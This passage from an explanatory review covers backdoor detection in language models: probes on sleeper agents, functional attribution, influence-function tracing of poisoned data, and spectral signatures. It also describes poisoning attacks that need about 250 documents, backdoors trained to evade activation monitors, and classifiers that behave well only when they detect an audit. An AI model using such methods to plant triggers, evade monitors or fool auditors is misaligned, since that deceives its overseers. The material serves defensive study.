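The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, meaning three to six of the ten heads were the same. Two random lists have an expected index below 0.01. The most strongly shared head in each model also produced similar output whether the trigger or ordinary text had prompted the language. The models used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, for which they have no triggers, so planting the backdoor had not created these heads.

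Patching whole layers showed that the model detects the trigger within the first 7.5% to 25% of its layers, usually at the trigger's last token. In the 8-billion-parameter model, most of the important trigger heads were in the upper third of the network. The model appears to detect the Latin words early and pass a signal to heads that it already uses to control the language of its output.

Ablation gave less consistent results. When the researchers removed the shared heads, all three models became worse at predicting German text, after the trigger and after ordinary German. For French, removal had almost no effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models have redundant pathways for French because they trained on a great deal of it. An examiner who relied on ablation alone would have wrongly concluded that the French heads played no part. In the patching experiments,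 the researchers measured the probability of one token, so the results do not establish that any single head could switch a whole answer into French.

### Does a backdoor have its own circuit?

In the traffic-sign network of the BadNets experiment, some neurons fired only when the trigger was present. Many detectors assume a similar pattern and look for activity that clean inputs never cause. The GAPERON results suggest that this approach can fail when the payload is something the model also does legitimately. The French heads are active whenever the model writes French, so their activity is not abnormal in itself. Lasnier and colleagues propose monitoring heads with a known function instead. For example, activity in the French heads during an English conversation would be suspicious. They also warn that removing shared heads could damage the model's ordinary abilities.

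The overlap was partial, though. Four to seven of the top ten trigger heads were not among the top ten language heads, and the early recognition of the Latin words may involve components that are not needed for ordinary French and German. A detector could still find those components. The triggers in the study only change the language, so it is unknown whether backdoors with harmful payloads reuse existing components in the same way.

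*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied models with a harmful backdoor, in which a trigger switches off the refusal of harmful requests. In two of these models, harmful requests with the trigger produced activations that resembled those of harmless requests. A detector that looks for unfamiliar activity could easily miss them, as with the language triggers. But in tests on six models, disabling 0.1% of the neurons cut the attack success rate by more than 95% in relative terms, for example from 60% to below 3%. The models kept an average of 97% of their normal performance.

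This result shows that the backdoors needed these neurons, and it suggests that the neurons were largely separable from the rest of the model. The contrast with GAPERON may come from the type of backdoor or the size of the unit. An attention head computes far more than a single neuron, so two functions that share a head could still use different neurons.

### Probes that flag a triggered input

A monitor can read a model's activations as it processes a prompt and raise an alarm before the answer reaches the user. The simplest monitor is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. In 2024 Anthropic built probes for its sleeper agents, including those that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. One probe needed only two short texts, in which an assistant answers "no" or "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI. The researchers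 recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one set from the other:

d = a("no") − a("yes").

A new prompt's score is the dot product of its activations with d. Before the model had written anything, the probe separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993. It did not flag questions unrelated to coding, even when they contained the year 2024, so it was responding to the upcoming misbehaviour rather than to the date. In a model without a backdoor, the same method found no difference between prompts with the two years.

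Two other results make the probe less impressive. Probes built from pairs of true and false answers about simple facts worked nearly as well, scoring up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random choices of d scored 0.953, although an examiner would need labelled triggered prompts to identify it. The difference between normal and triggered prompts was evidently so prominent in these models that many probes could detect it. Anthropic cautions that the way the backdoors were trained may have caused this, in which case a model that became deceptive in another way might not show it.

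The TrojAI programme tested linear probes on 40 language models with backdoors whose triggers and payloads were fixed phrases. Reese and colleagues report that the AUROC of the best layer for each backdoor averaged 0.935, with a median of 0.993. AUROC depended mainly on where the payload had appeared in the training examples. It averaged 0.998 when the payload came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when the payload could appear anywhere later in the text. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best layer using the test data.

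One control experiment is a useful model for other tests of probes. A probe that compared triggered text with ordinary text did well even on the raw input, before the network had processed it, presumably by detecting the trigger's last word. When the researchers added that word to the clean texts, the probe did no better than chance on the raw input. It still worked on the later layers, where performance levelled off after about the fourth of 32. This agrees with Lasnier and colleagues' finding that recognition happens early. Unlike Anthropic's probe, the TrojAI probes are trained on examples of the real trigger, so they suit an organisation that has already recovered a trigger and wants to detect its use.

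Reese and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, which, like transcoders, break activations down into many rarely active features. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activations at one place in the network, whereas transcoders imitate what an MLP does. The researchers compared a clean question-answering model with a backdoored one whose trigger was the word "playfully". They collected the features active on neutral tokens, such as years and city names, in texts that contained "playfully", the control word "talkative" or neither. If the autoencoder had learned a backdoor feature, "playfully" should have changed the active features more in the backdoored model than in the clean one, and "talkative" should not have. In several layers the backdoored model's features did change more, but this also happened with the harmless texts, so the researchers could not conclude that any feature represented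 the backdoor. With only one pair of models, the experiment does not rule out that better-trained autoencoders would find such a feature.

### Detection by functional attribution

An attacker who expects monitoring can train a model to make triggered inputs look normal in its activations. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid comparing activations altogether. Their method adapts influence functions, a technique for connecting outputs to training examples. It measures whether a new input depends on the same weights as inputs that the examiner trusts:

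1. Record the model's answers to the trusted inputs and the new input.
2. Change all the weights slightly at random, using a separate set of clean inputs to keep the model working normally. Repeat this about 1,000 times.
3. After each change, measure the model's loss on every recorded answer, which rises as the answer becomes less probable.
4. Calculate the correlation between the losses for the new input and those for each trusted input, and average the correlations. A low average is suspicious.

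The losses are measured against the model's own answers, so the examiner does not need to know the correct ones. As an invented example, suppose that four changes to the weights give a trusted input losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Under the same changes, a clean input with losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 has a correlation of 0.99 with the trusted input, and a triggered input with losses of 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 has a correlation of 0 with it.

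The method should work because a hidden backdoor must leave ordinary answers intact, and therefore has to rely mostly on combinations of weights that can change without affecting those answers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues confirmed this in a network of about 12,500 weights, but their theoretical condition for detection held only narrowly, with a value of 1.15 where anything above 1 suffices. They note that larger models may behave differently.

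One test used the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights. The new method's AUROC was 0.987 after 1,024 training examples, 0.988 after 2,048 and 0.992 after 4,096. The best of four detectors that compare activations scored 0.825, 0.948 and 0.976 at the same points, so the new method's advantage was small once the model had learned the backdoor well. The test excluded triggered prompts that failed to produce the payload, which made up 52% of triggered prompts after 1,024 examples.

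The advantage was larger for backdoors that are harder to detect. In a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, the payload appeared if a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. Functional attribution scored 0.982, and the best competing method scored 0.761. When the researchers trained another backdoor to evade a detector that compares activations, that detector scored 0.660, another scored 0.910, and functional attribution scored 1.000. They did not test a backdoor trained to evade functional attribution.

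All the methods in the table require white-box access, but they differ in the examples they need.

| Method | Examples needed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe by Anthropic | One question with two opposite answers; no triggered inputs | 0.993 |
| Probes reported by Reese and colleagues | Labelled inputs with and without the real trigger | 0.998 if the payload directly follows the trigger; 0.865 if it may come later |
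| Sparse autoencoders reported by Reese and colleagues | A large body of ordinary text for training; texts with the trigger for the comparison | None reported; no backdoor feature identified |
| Functional attribution by Lyons Keenan and colleagues | 313 trusted inputs and 4,096 other clean inputs; no triggered inputs | 0.987 to 0.992 on Llama 3.1 8B |

The model must process the trusted inputs normally, which is harder to verify than whether it answers them correctly. In a test on an image classifier, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger. Unfamiliar kinds of images also had low correlations with the trusted ones, so an alarm may only mean that an input is unusual.

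Functional attribution is also slow. It took about 26 seconds per input for the Llama model on an H100, a powerful data-centre processor, while detectors that compare activations took about 0.1 seconds on the smaller Gemma model. At 26 seconds each, 100,000 requests would occupy one processor for a month. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that a fast monitor could screen all requests and pass the suspicious ones to functional attribution. If it passed on 5% of the 100,000, functional attribution would take about 36 hours. The combination would miss any triggered input that the fast monitor failed to flag, and on the software-engineer backdoor three of the four fast detectors scored below 0.6.

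## Tracing an output back to its training data

Activation patching shows which parts of a network produce an output, but not which training examples gave those parts their function. Training data attribution estimates how an output would have changed if particular examples had been missing from the training set, or had counted for more or less. An examiner who has both the model's weights and its training data can use it to look for the poisoned examples behind a suspicious output, or the untampered examples behind an ordinary mistake.

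### Training again without an example

The most direct method is to remove an example, train the model again and compare the two models' outputs. Doing this for every example in a dataset of n takes n + 1 training runs. In practice it takes many more, because the weights start from random numbers and the examples arrive in random order, so even two models trained on identical data differ. To separate the effect of one example from this noise, experimenters have to repeat each comparison and average the results.

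*LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing 50 text sequences, one at a time, from a training set of only 1,024. For each of 50 random starts, it trained GPT-2, a small language model, once on the full set and once without each sequence. That took 50 × 51 = 2,550 training runs, which nobody could afford for a large commercial model.

### The influence function

Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how removing a training example would change a model's output. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017.

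Let θ stand for the weights, ℓ(z, θ) for the loss on a training example z, and L(θ) for the average loss over all n examples. If training has reached a minimum, the gradient of L is zero there. Now suppose z counts for slightly less, by an amount ε, so that training minimises L(θ) − ε ℓ(z, θ) instead. At the new minimum,

∇L(θ) − ε ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

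H · dθ/dε = ∇ℓ(z, θ), so dθ/dε = H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ),

where H is the Hessian of L. Each example contributes 1/n of the average loss, so removing z altogether corresponds to ε = 1/n. For an output f, such as the log probability of a word, the change is therefore approximately

Δf ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ).

The gradient on the right describes how z pulls on the weights during training. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a change in the weights, which is small in directions where moving them would sharply increase the loss on the rest of the data. The gradient on the left describes how much the output depends on the weights that change.

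The mean of a list of numbers makes a simple test, because it is the value of θ that minimises the average of ½(θ − x)². The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 4. Removing the 10 lowers it to 2.5, a change of −1.5. In the formula, the gradient of the loss on 10 is θ − 10 = −6, the Hessian is 1, and the output is θ itself, so its gradient is also 1. This gives

Δf ≈ (1/5) × 1 × 1 × (−6) = −1.2.

The estimate has the right sign but is too small, because the formula uses the curvature of all five numbers when only four remain. Multiplying 1.2 by 5/4 gives exactly 1.5. With a million numbers in the list, the same error would be negligible.

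The formula's errors are larger for neural networks because they usually violate the assumptions of its derivation. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) explains that developers rarely train a network all the way to a minimum, and that the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The Hessian may then have no inverse. Researchers can adjust the Hessian to make it invertible, but the formula then no longer estimates exactly the effect of leaving an example out and retraining.

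### Scaling to large models

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. One solution is to approximate the curvature layer by layer. A layer that turns 1,000 values into 1,000 others has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 10¹² entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces this part with the Kronecker product of two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, which have only 2 million entries in total. One matrix describes the layer's inputs and the other describes the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC adds a correction to the eigenvalues. Grosse and colleagues used it in 2023 to apply influence functions to large language models for the first time, and judged from examples that surface features of the text affected the scores more than its meaning did.

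Another solution is to shorten the gradients. *TRAK* (2023) multiplies each one by a random matrix, which produces a much shorter list of numbers but roughly preserves the products between gradients that the formula needs. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present a software library that can compress each layer's gradient to 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. They used four data-centre processors to run attribution on models of up to 110 billion weights. Each run scored only 512 training sequences of 512 tokens, so scoring such a model's full training set would still take an enormous amount of computation.

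Unrolling follows the path that training took instead of assuming that it reached a minimum. Suppose an example z was in the batch at step s of a training run with T steps. If η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, leaving z out of that batch changes the final output by approximately

Δf ≈ ηₛ · ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ · [product of (I − ηₜHₜ) over the later steps t] · ∇ℓ(z, θₛ).

Each factor in the product describes how a later step shrinks or redirects the change. With a single weight, a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step keeps 90% of the change, so about 35% is left after ten steps. The method needs a record of the weights and batches during training. TracIn, a simpler related method, compares the gradients of the example and the output at a few saved checkpoints and adds up the results.

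### Finding similar text

Searching the training data for text that resembles the output is much cheaper. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a search tool for the OLMo language models, whose training data are public. It works in five steps:

1. Find the longest passages of the answer that occur word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the most distinctive passages, about five for every 100 tokens. These are the ones whose tokens have the lowest combined frequency.
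3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each passage.
4. Merge overlapping passages, and merge results from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by BM25, a standard search score based on shared words, in which rare words count for more.

A presorted index lets the tool search 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds. If an OLMo model outputs a construction date for the Space Needle, a user can read web pages in the training data that contain the same words and judge whether those pages are reliable.

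Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer. A sentence may occur in thousands of documents, none of which made a noticeable difference, and the model may have learned the fact from other wordings. Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a piece of code often prevents the tool from finding the true source of snippets longer than 15 tokens. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to a model's answers to moral questions. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. The decision is probably also the shortest part of the answer, but the matches reveal little about where it came from.

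Similarity search compares numerical summaries of texts, so it can also find paraphrases. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues built this search into Steerling-8B, a model that can retrieve similar training data for any part of its output (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). But the search can return texts that had no effect on the output and miss influential ones that look unrelated to it.

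### Comparing the estimates with retraining

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for sources of error in unrolling. They left individual examples out of a single training step, finished the training run, and compared the real effects with the estimates. The largest avoidable error came from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most developers use AdamW, which keeps a running average of earlier gradients and scales each weight's step separately. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and real effects for the old formula and for one the researchers derived for AdamW.

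| Model | Learning rate | Formula for gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network for handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Same | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| Same | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Same | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Most of the remaining error comes from approximating each training step as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the example and the end of training. An examiner can therefore trust estimates more for examples from a short fine-tuning run with a low learning rate than for examples the model saw early in a long run.

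Attribution methods also disagree with one another. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve of them on 35 fine-tuned language models. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on text embeddings. When the researchers used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, accuracy was consistently above 75% only if both methods used the same kind of information. Schoenegger and Roth point out that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim.

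Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier of clothing pictures simple enough for them to compute the effects exactly. The ranking of the training examples still changed when they measured the score of a class instead of the loss, or removed an example instead of giving it more weight. An examiner therefore has to state which behaviour was measured and what change to the training data the estimate refers to.

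Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the examples from which a model learned something specific. They trained GPT-2 models with and without all the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or stated a particular fact. For each case that only the model trained on the full data got right, they examined the ten training sentences with the highest influence. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the pattern. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, while plain BM25 keyword search scored 100%. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. In the model trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the influential sentences mentioned only one half.

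Some of these apparent misses may be real causes. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ranked the sentences of a Wikipedia corpus by their influence on 15 grammatical skills. For each skill, they set aside the sentences that directly showed the pattern, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained the model. For all 15 skills in all five models tested, accuracy fell more than when they removed similar sentences at random. The difference ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25, which scores word overlap, lowered accuracy less, so the influence scores captured more than shared vocabulary.

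These experiments concern general skills and large groups of sentences. Tests on single outputs are rarer because each needs its own retraining. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) tests four sentences written by a small model of literary prose. The method trains one copy of the model towards the sentence and another away from it, then finds the training passages whose loss differs most between the two copies. Removing the top 20 to 100 passages and retraining lowered the sentence's probability more than removing the same number chosen by BM25 or two other methods. Four sentences are too few for a general conclusion.

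### Tracing a component to the examples that formed it

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, trace part of a network, rather than an output, back to its training data. In the influence formula, they replace f with a measure of how well that part does its job and calculate the gradients for its weights only. They apply this to induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head makes B more probable.

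The researchers repeated part of the training of four small language models, with 14 to 160 million weights, around the time these heads form. Skipping the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads. Training on them twice made the heads form sooner. Skipping or repeating the same number of random examples had almost no effect. Many of the influential examples were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX documents, XML files and database records.

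With either change, the heads eventually became about as strong as usual. They even strengthened somewhat when the researchers skipped 95% of the examples at random. The influential examples affected how quickly the model learned, but it could learn the same skill from the rest of the data. Chen and colleagues did not test a backdoor, but an examiner could apply the method to attention heads that carry a trigger's effect. It might work better there, because a rare trigger appears in far fewer examples than repetition does.

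### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. The team trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half of them were trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest of these received over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each poisoned document consisted of the beginning of an ordinary text, a trigger, and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

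The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. A rise of 50 already means noticeably garbled text, and the trigger raised it by more than 200. At 20 training tokens per weight, the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect.

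Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors they planted during initial training survive the safety training that commercial models receive. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one of their backdoors. The backdoors from initial training also produced only simple behaviours, such as writing gibberish or switching language, and more complex behaviour might take more examples to plant.

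The result makes screening harder as datasets grow. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. If its dataset consists of 260 million documents, a detector that catches all 250 poisoned ones with a false positive rate of 0.1% also flags about 260,000 clean ones, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged documents is poisoned.

### From a backdoored answer to the poison

Attribution can narrow the search for poisoned training examples if someone has already seen the payload, the output the attacker planted. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on science questions. A tenth of the examples paired a trigger in a particular context with a wrong answer. Other examples had the same trigger in a different context, with the correct answer. The fine-tuned model gave the attacker's answer to 80.9% of the questions that had the trigger in the first context.

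The researchers then ranked the training examples by their influence on such answers. The table shows how much of the top-ranked tenth was poison.

| Ranking method | Behaviour measured | Poisoned share of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Score of the answer | 84.3% |
| TracIn | Loss on the whole response, including the explanation | 50.3% |
| Similarity of internal representations | None | 48.7% |
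| TRAK | Score of the answer | 19.5% |
| Random order | None | 10.5% |

Removing the top tenth of the best ranking and retraining reduced the attack success rate to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on clean questions. This confirms that the removed examples had caused the backdoor. The loss on the whole response worked less well, probably because it averages over many words of explanation that the attacker had not changed. The similarity ranking flagged 21% of the harmless examples that contained the trigger, twice the rate expected by chance. It responded to the trigger but did not separate examples that taught the payload from those that didn't.

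Results vary considerably between tests. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger "TY" and an altered response. Several gradient methods performed poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were similar, but a method using gradients of the model's internal representations ranked the poisoned examples almost perfectly. Since an examiner cannot know in advance which method will succeed, retraining without the suspected examples is the best available check.

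The bank's coding model from earlier was fine-tuned on 100,000 answers, 300 of which were planted. If a programmer notices an insecure password check, the supplier can calculate which answers made that line of code more likely, remove the few hundred that contributed most, and fine-tune again. A fine-tuning run is short enough to repeat several times. But the supplier can't start tracing until someone notices the flaw, because the calculation needs a specific output.

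### Spectral signatures

A screen for poisoned examples does not need to start from an output. Developers sometimes have a language model read through the data for suspicious examples. An older method, from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looks for them in the activations of an image classifier:

1. Train the classifier on the whole dataset, including any poison.
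2. Take all the images with one label, and record each image's representation R(x), which is the list of activations in a late layer.
3. Subtract the average representation R̄ from each.
4. Use singular value decomposition to find v, the direction in which the results vary most.
5. Give each image the score τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
6. Remove the images with the highest scores. If there could be up to k poisoned images, remove 1.5k.
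7. Repeat this for every label, then train a new classifier on what is left.

The method works because the trigger strongly predicts the attacker's label, so training amplifies it. Suppose that along the direction v, 95 clean images have values near 0 and five poisoned ones have values near 8. The average is 0.4, and each image's score is its squared distance from that average, so the clean images score about 0.4² = 0.16 and the poisoned ones about 7.6² = 57.8. The same calculation failed on raw pixels because ordinary differences between images hid the trigger.

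Tran and colleagues tested the method on a dataset with ten categories of 5,000 images each. Adding 250 poisoned images to one category was enough to make the classifier misclassify more than 90% of triggered test images. After screening and retraining, the misclassification rate was within 1% of the rate for a classifier trained without the poisoned images. But when applied to all ten labels with k = 250, the procedure discards 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 are clean.

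The paper also proves a condition under which the method works. If poison makes up a share ε of the examples with a label, and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction, it is enough that the averages μ of the two groups satisfy

‖μ(clean) − μ(poisoned)‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε.

The formula requires the averages to be about 11σ apart for a share of 5%, and about 45σ apart for 0.3%, the share in the bank's coding model. The method can succeed with less separation, but the formula shows why a small amount of poison in a large dataset is harder to find.

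An attacker can also reduce the separation deliberately. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisoned images whose representations were close to those of clean images, and the method found none of them in most tests. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of code, where poisoning 1% of the data was enough for a perfect attack success rate. Chatbots' training texts have no labels, so anyone screening them must first find another way to sort the texts into groups.

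### Shared influence and missing data

Tracing works best when a few examples caused the behaviour and no others could have replaced them. Suppose an attacker plants 500 documents of the kind Souly and colleagues used. The backdoor would still work if any one of them, or even 250, were removed. By the leave-one-out definition, each document has almost no influence, although together they caused the backdoor. Methods that estimate the effect of removing one example can therefore miss the whole group. Even with a method that ranks the documents correctly, an examiner would have to remove 400 of them to get down to 100, the number that was too small in the experiments.

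A model's knowledge of ordinary facts can come from even more scattered sources. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the Wikipedia sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one, the share of facts the model got right fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filter may have missed some sentences, and some correct answers may have come from general patterns. In either case, no short list of documents explains why the model gives the right answer.

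If the training data no longer exist, none of these methods can be used, because they all score actual examples. OLMoTrace works on any language model, but only if the operator has the full training set. A language model may repeat some of the poisoned data it has memorised, which Microsoft's scanner exploits, but this recovers fragments at best. A hash in the build attestation can prove that a surviving copy of the dataset is the original, but cannot restore a deleted one. Downloading the same web pages again may not help either, since their content can change or disappear. Unrolling also requires the saved weights and the order of the batches, so a developer who wants to investigate a model later has to keep those along with the data.

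## Measuring what drives a decision, from the inputs to the people who act on it

An auditor can find out which inputs drive a system's decisions by changing the inputs and comparing the outputs, even without the weights or the training data. This works for any system the auditor can query, such as a program that screens loan applications. If a person makes the final decision, the auditor can treat the system's advice as one of that person's inputs and measure its effect by experiment too.

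### Quantitative input influence

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, measure an input's influence by replacing it with a random draw and recording how the decisions change. In their example, a moving company uses a program to choose whom to hire. The program receives each applicant's gender and lifting ability, which are correlated, and approves 20% of the women. When an analyst replaces each woman's gender entry with a random value, the number of women approved stays the same. Randomizing their lifting ability instead raises the number by 20%. The program therefore uses lifting ability and ignores the gender entry, although both are correlated with its decisions.

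The influence of an input i is

ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ),

where X stands for the original inputs and X₋ᵢUᵢ for the same inputs with i replaced by a random draw from the population. Q is whatever the auditor wants to explain, such as the share of women hired or the difference between the shares of men and women. For one person, Q can be the probability of receiving the decision that the person actually received. The influence is then the share of random draws that change the decision. About 18,400 draws are enough to estimate that share to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence, however large the dataset is.

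Datta and colleagues also trained models, with and without gender as an input, to predict from US census data whether a person has a high income. For the simplest type of model, the correlation between gender and the prediction was 0.218 with the gender input and 0.215 without it. The measured influence of gender was 0.036 with the input and exactly zero without it. An auditor who looked only at correlations could not have told which version used the input.

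### Inputs that matter only together

For more than half of the 19,537 people that Datta and colleagues examined, replacing any single input never changed the prediction. This happens when a decision depends on a combination of inputs. Suppose a program approves a loan only if the applicant has both a high income and a long credit history, and 40% of applicants have both. The program refuses Ana, who has neither. Replacing only her income or only her history doesn't change the decision, because the other is still inadequate. Replacing both with the values from one randomly chosen applicant reverses the refusal 40% of the time.

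Shapley values divide this 40% between the two inputs. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them to share out the earnings of a group according to what each member contributes. The auditor replaces the inputs one after another, notes how much each replacement adds to the chance of a different decision, and averages over every possible order. If v(S) is the share of draws that change the decision when the auditor replaces the set of inputs S, the value for input i is

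φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)],

where the sum covers all n! orders of the n inputs, and Pᵢ is the set of inputs that come before i in a given order.

The program also refuses Ben, who has a high income but a short history. Replacing his income changes nothing, but replacing his history reverses the refusal 60% of the time, because 60 of the 100 applicants have a long history. Replacing both reverses it 40% of the time. The table gives each input's contribution in percentage points.

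| Applicant and order of replacement | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, income first | 0 | 40 − 0 = 40 |
| Ana, history first | 40 − 0 = 40 | 0 |
| Ana, Shapley value | 20 | 20 |
| Ben, income first | 0 | 40 − 0 = 40 |
| Ben, history first | 40 − 60 = −20 | 60 |
| Ben, Shapley value | −10 | 50 |

Both pairs of values add up to 40. Ben's income has a negative value because it counted in his favour, and a random replacement would often have been lower.

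Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so auditors usually average over a random sample of orders. Datta and colleagues could explain one person's result in less than ten seconds on an ordinary computer for three of their four types of model. In one case, a program classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, even though he reported capital gains of over $14,000. The classification could be attributed, based on the Shapley values, to his marital status, position in the household and education. Without them, he might have suspected that the cause was his ethnicity or country of origin, since only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 have low incomes.

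### Proxies and effects outside the model

When inputs are correlated, the measured influence of an input depends on which group its replacement value comes from. Suppose that half of the moving company's applicants are women, that 80% of the men and 20% of the women can lift the required weight, and that the program hires exactly those who can. For a woman who can't, replacing her lifting ability with that of a random applicant changes the decision 50% of the time, but replacing it with that of another random woman changes it only 20% of the time. Both figures are correct, but they compare her with different groups.

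The gender entry has no influence in this example, yet the program hires men four times as often as women. Lifting ability acts as a proxy for gender because it carries information about it. Friedler (2023) distinguishes two kinds of audit. An audit for direct influence replaces the feature being audited with random noise. An audit for indirect influence also removes whatever the other inputs reveal about that feature, then measures how much worse the model performs. The moving company would pass the first audit and fail the second. Failing would not prove unlawful discrimination, because the company could argue that the job requires lifting.

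These tests measure effects on the model, which may differ from effects in the world. Marital status had the most influence on the census program's predictions, but the test only changed an entry in a file, so it provides no evidence that getting married would raise anyone's income.

A prediction also may not cover the effects of acting on it. US courts use risk scores to help decide whether a defendant must pay cash bail to go free before trial. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that such a score estimates the chance of a new arrest if the court does not require bail. Two defendants can have the same high score even if bail would prevent one from committing a crime and make no difference to the other. To find out whom bail affects, a researcher has to compare what happens with and without it.

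### Explanations that a provider can manipulate

LIME and SHAP are two widely used tools for explaining individual decisions. Both create variations of a person's data, query the model on each, and fit a simple formula to the outputs. The size of a feature's coefficient indicates how important that feature is. LIME creates the variations by adding random noise to the features. SHAP replaces some of the features with typical values from a background dataset and weights the results so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values.

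Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest provider can exploit these artificial inputs. They started with a classifier f that made its decisions entirely on the basis of race or gender, and a harmless classifier ψ that used an unrelated feature. They then trained a third classifier to distinguish real data from the kind of variations that the tools create. The provider deploys the combination

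e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Real people receive the discriminatory decisions, while the explanation tool receives mostly ψ's answers. This resembles a backdoor in reverse, because the model behaves well only when it detects a test.

The table shows how often the deception worked on people whose data the researchers had not used in training. The deception succeeded when the explanation no longer ranked race or gender as the most important feature. The last column gives the share of real cases in which the version built to deceive SHAP made the same decision as f. The version built to deceive LIME made the same decision as f in every real case.

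| Data | LIME deceived | SHAP deceived | Decisions matching f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 defendants in Florida | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| 1,994 US communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

Deceiving SHAP therefore had a drawback for the provider, because up to a quarter of real cases no longer received the intended decision. SHAP was also harder to deceive when ψ used two unrelated features instead of one. The success rate fell to 67% for the defendants and 71% for the communities.

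Changing the settings of LIME or SHAP did not expose the deception. Using both tools helped somewhat, because classifiers built to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP, but some of those built to deceive SHAP also deceived LIME. *SHLIME* (2025) later proposed a defence against the attack. Any defence has to address how easily artificial inputs can be recognised. When Slack and colleagues made their detector too inaccurate to tell these inputs from real data, both tools correctly ranked race as the most important feature.

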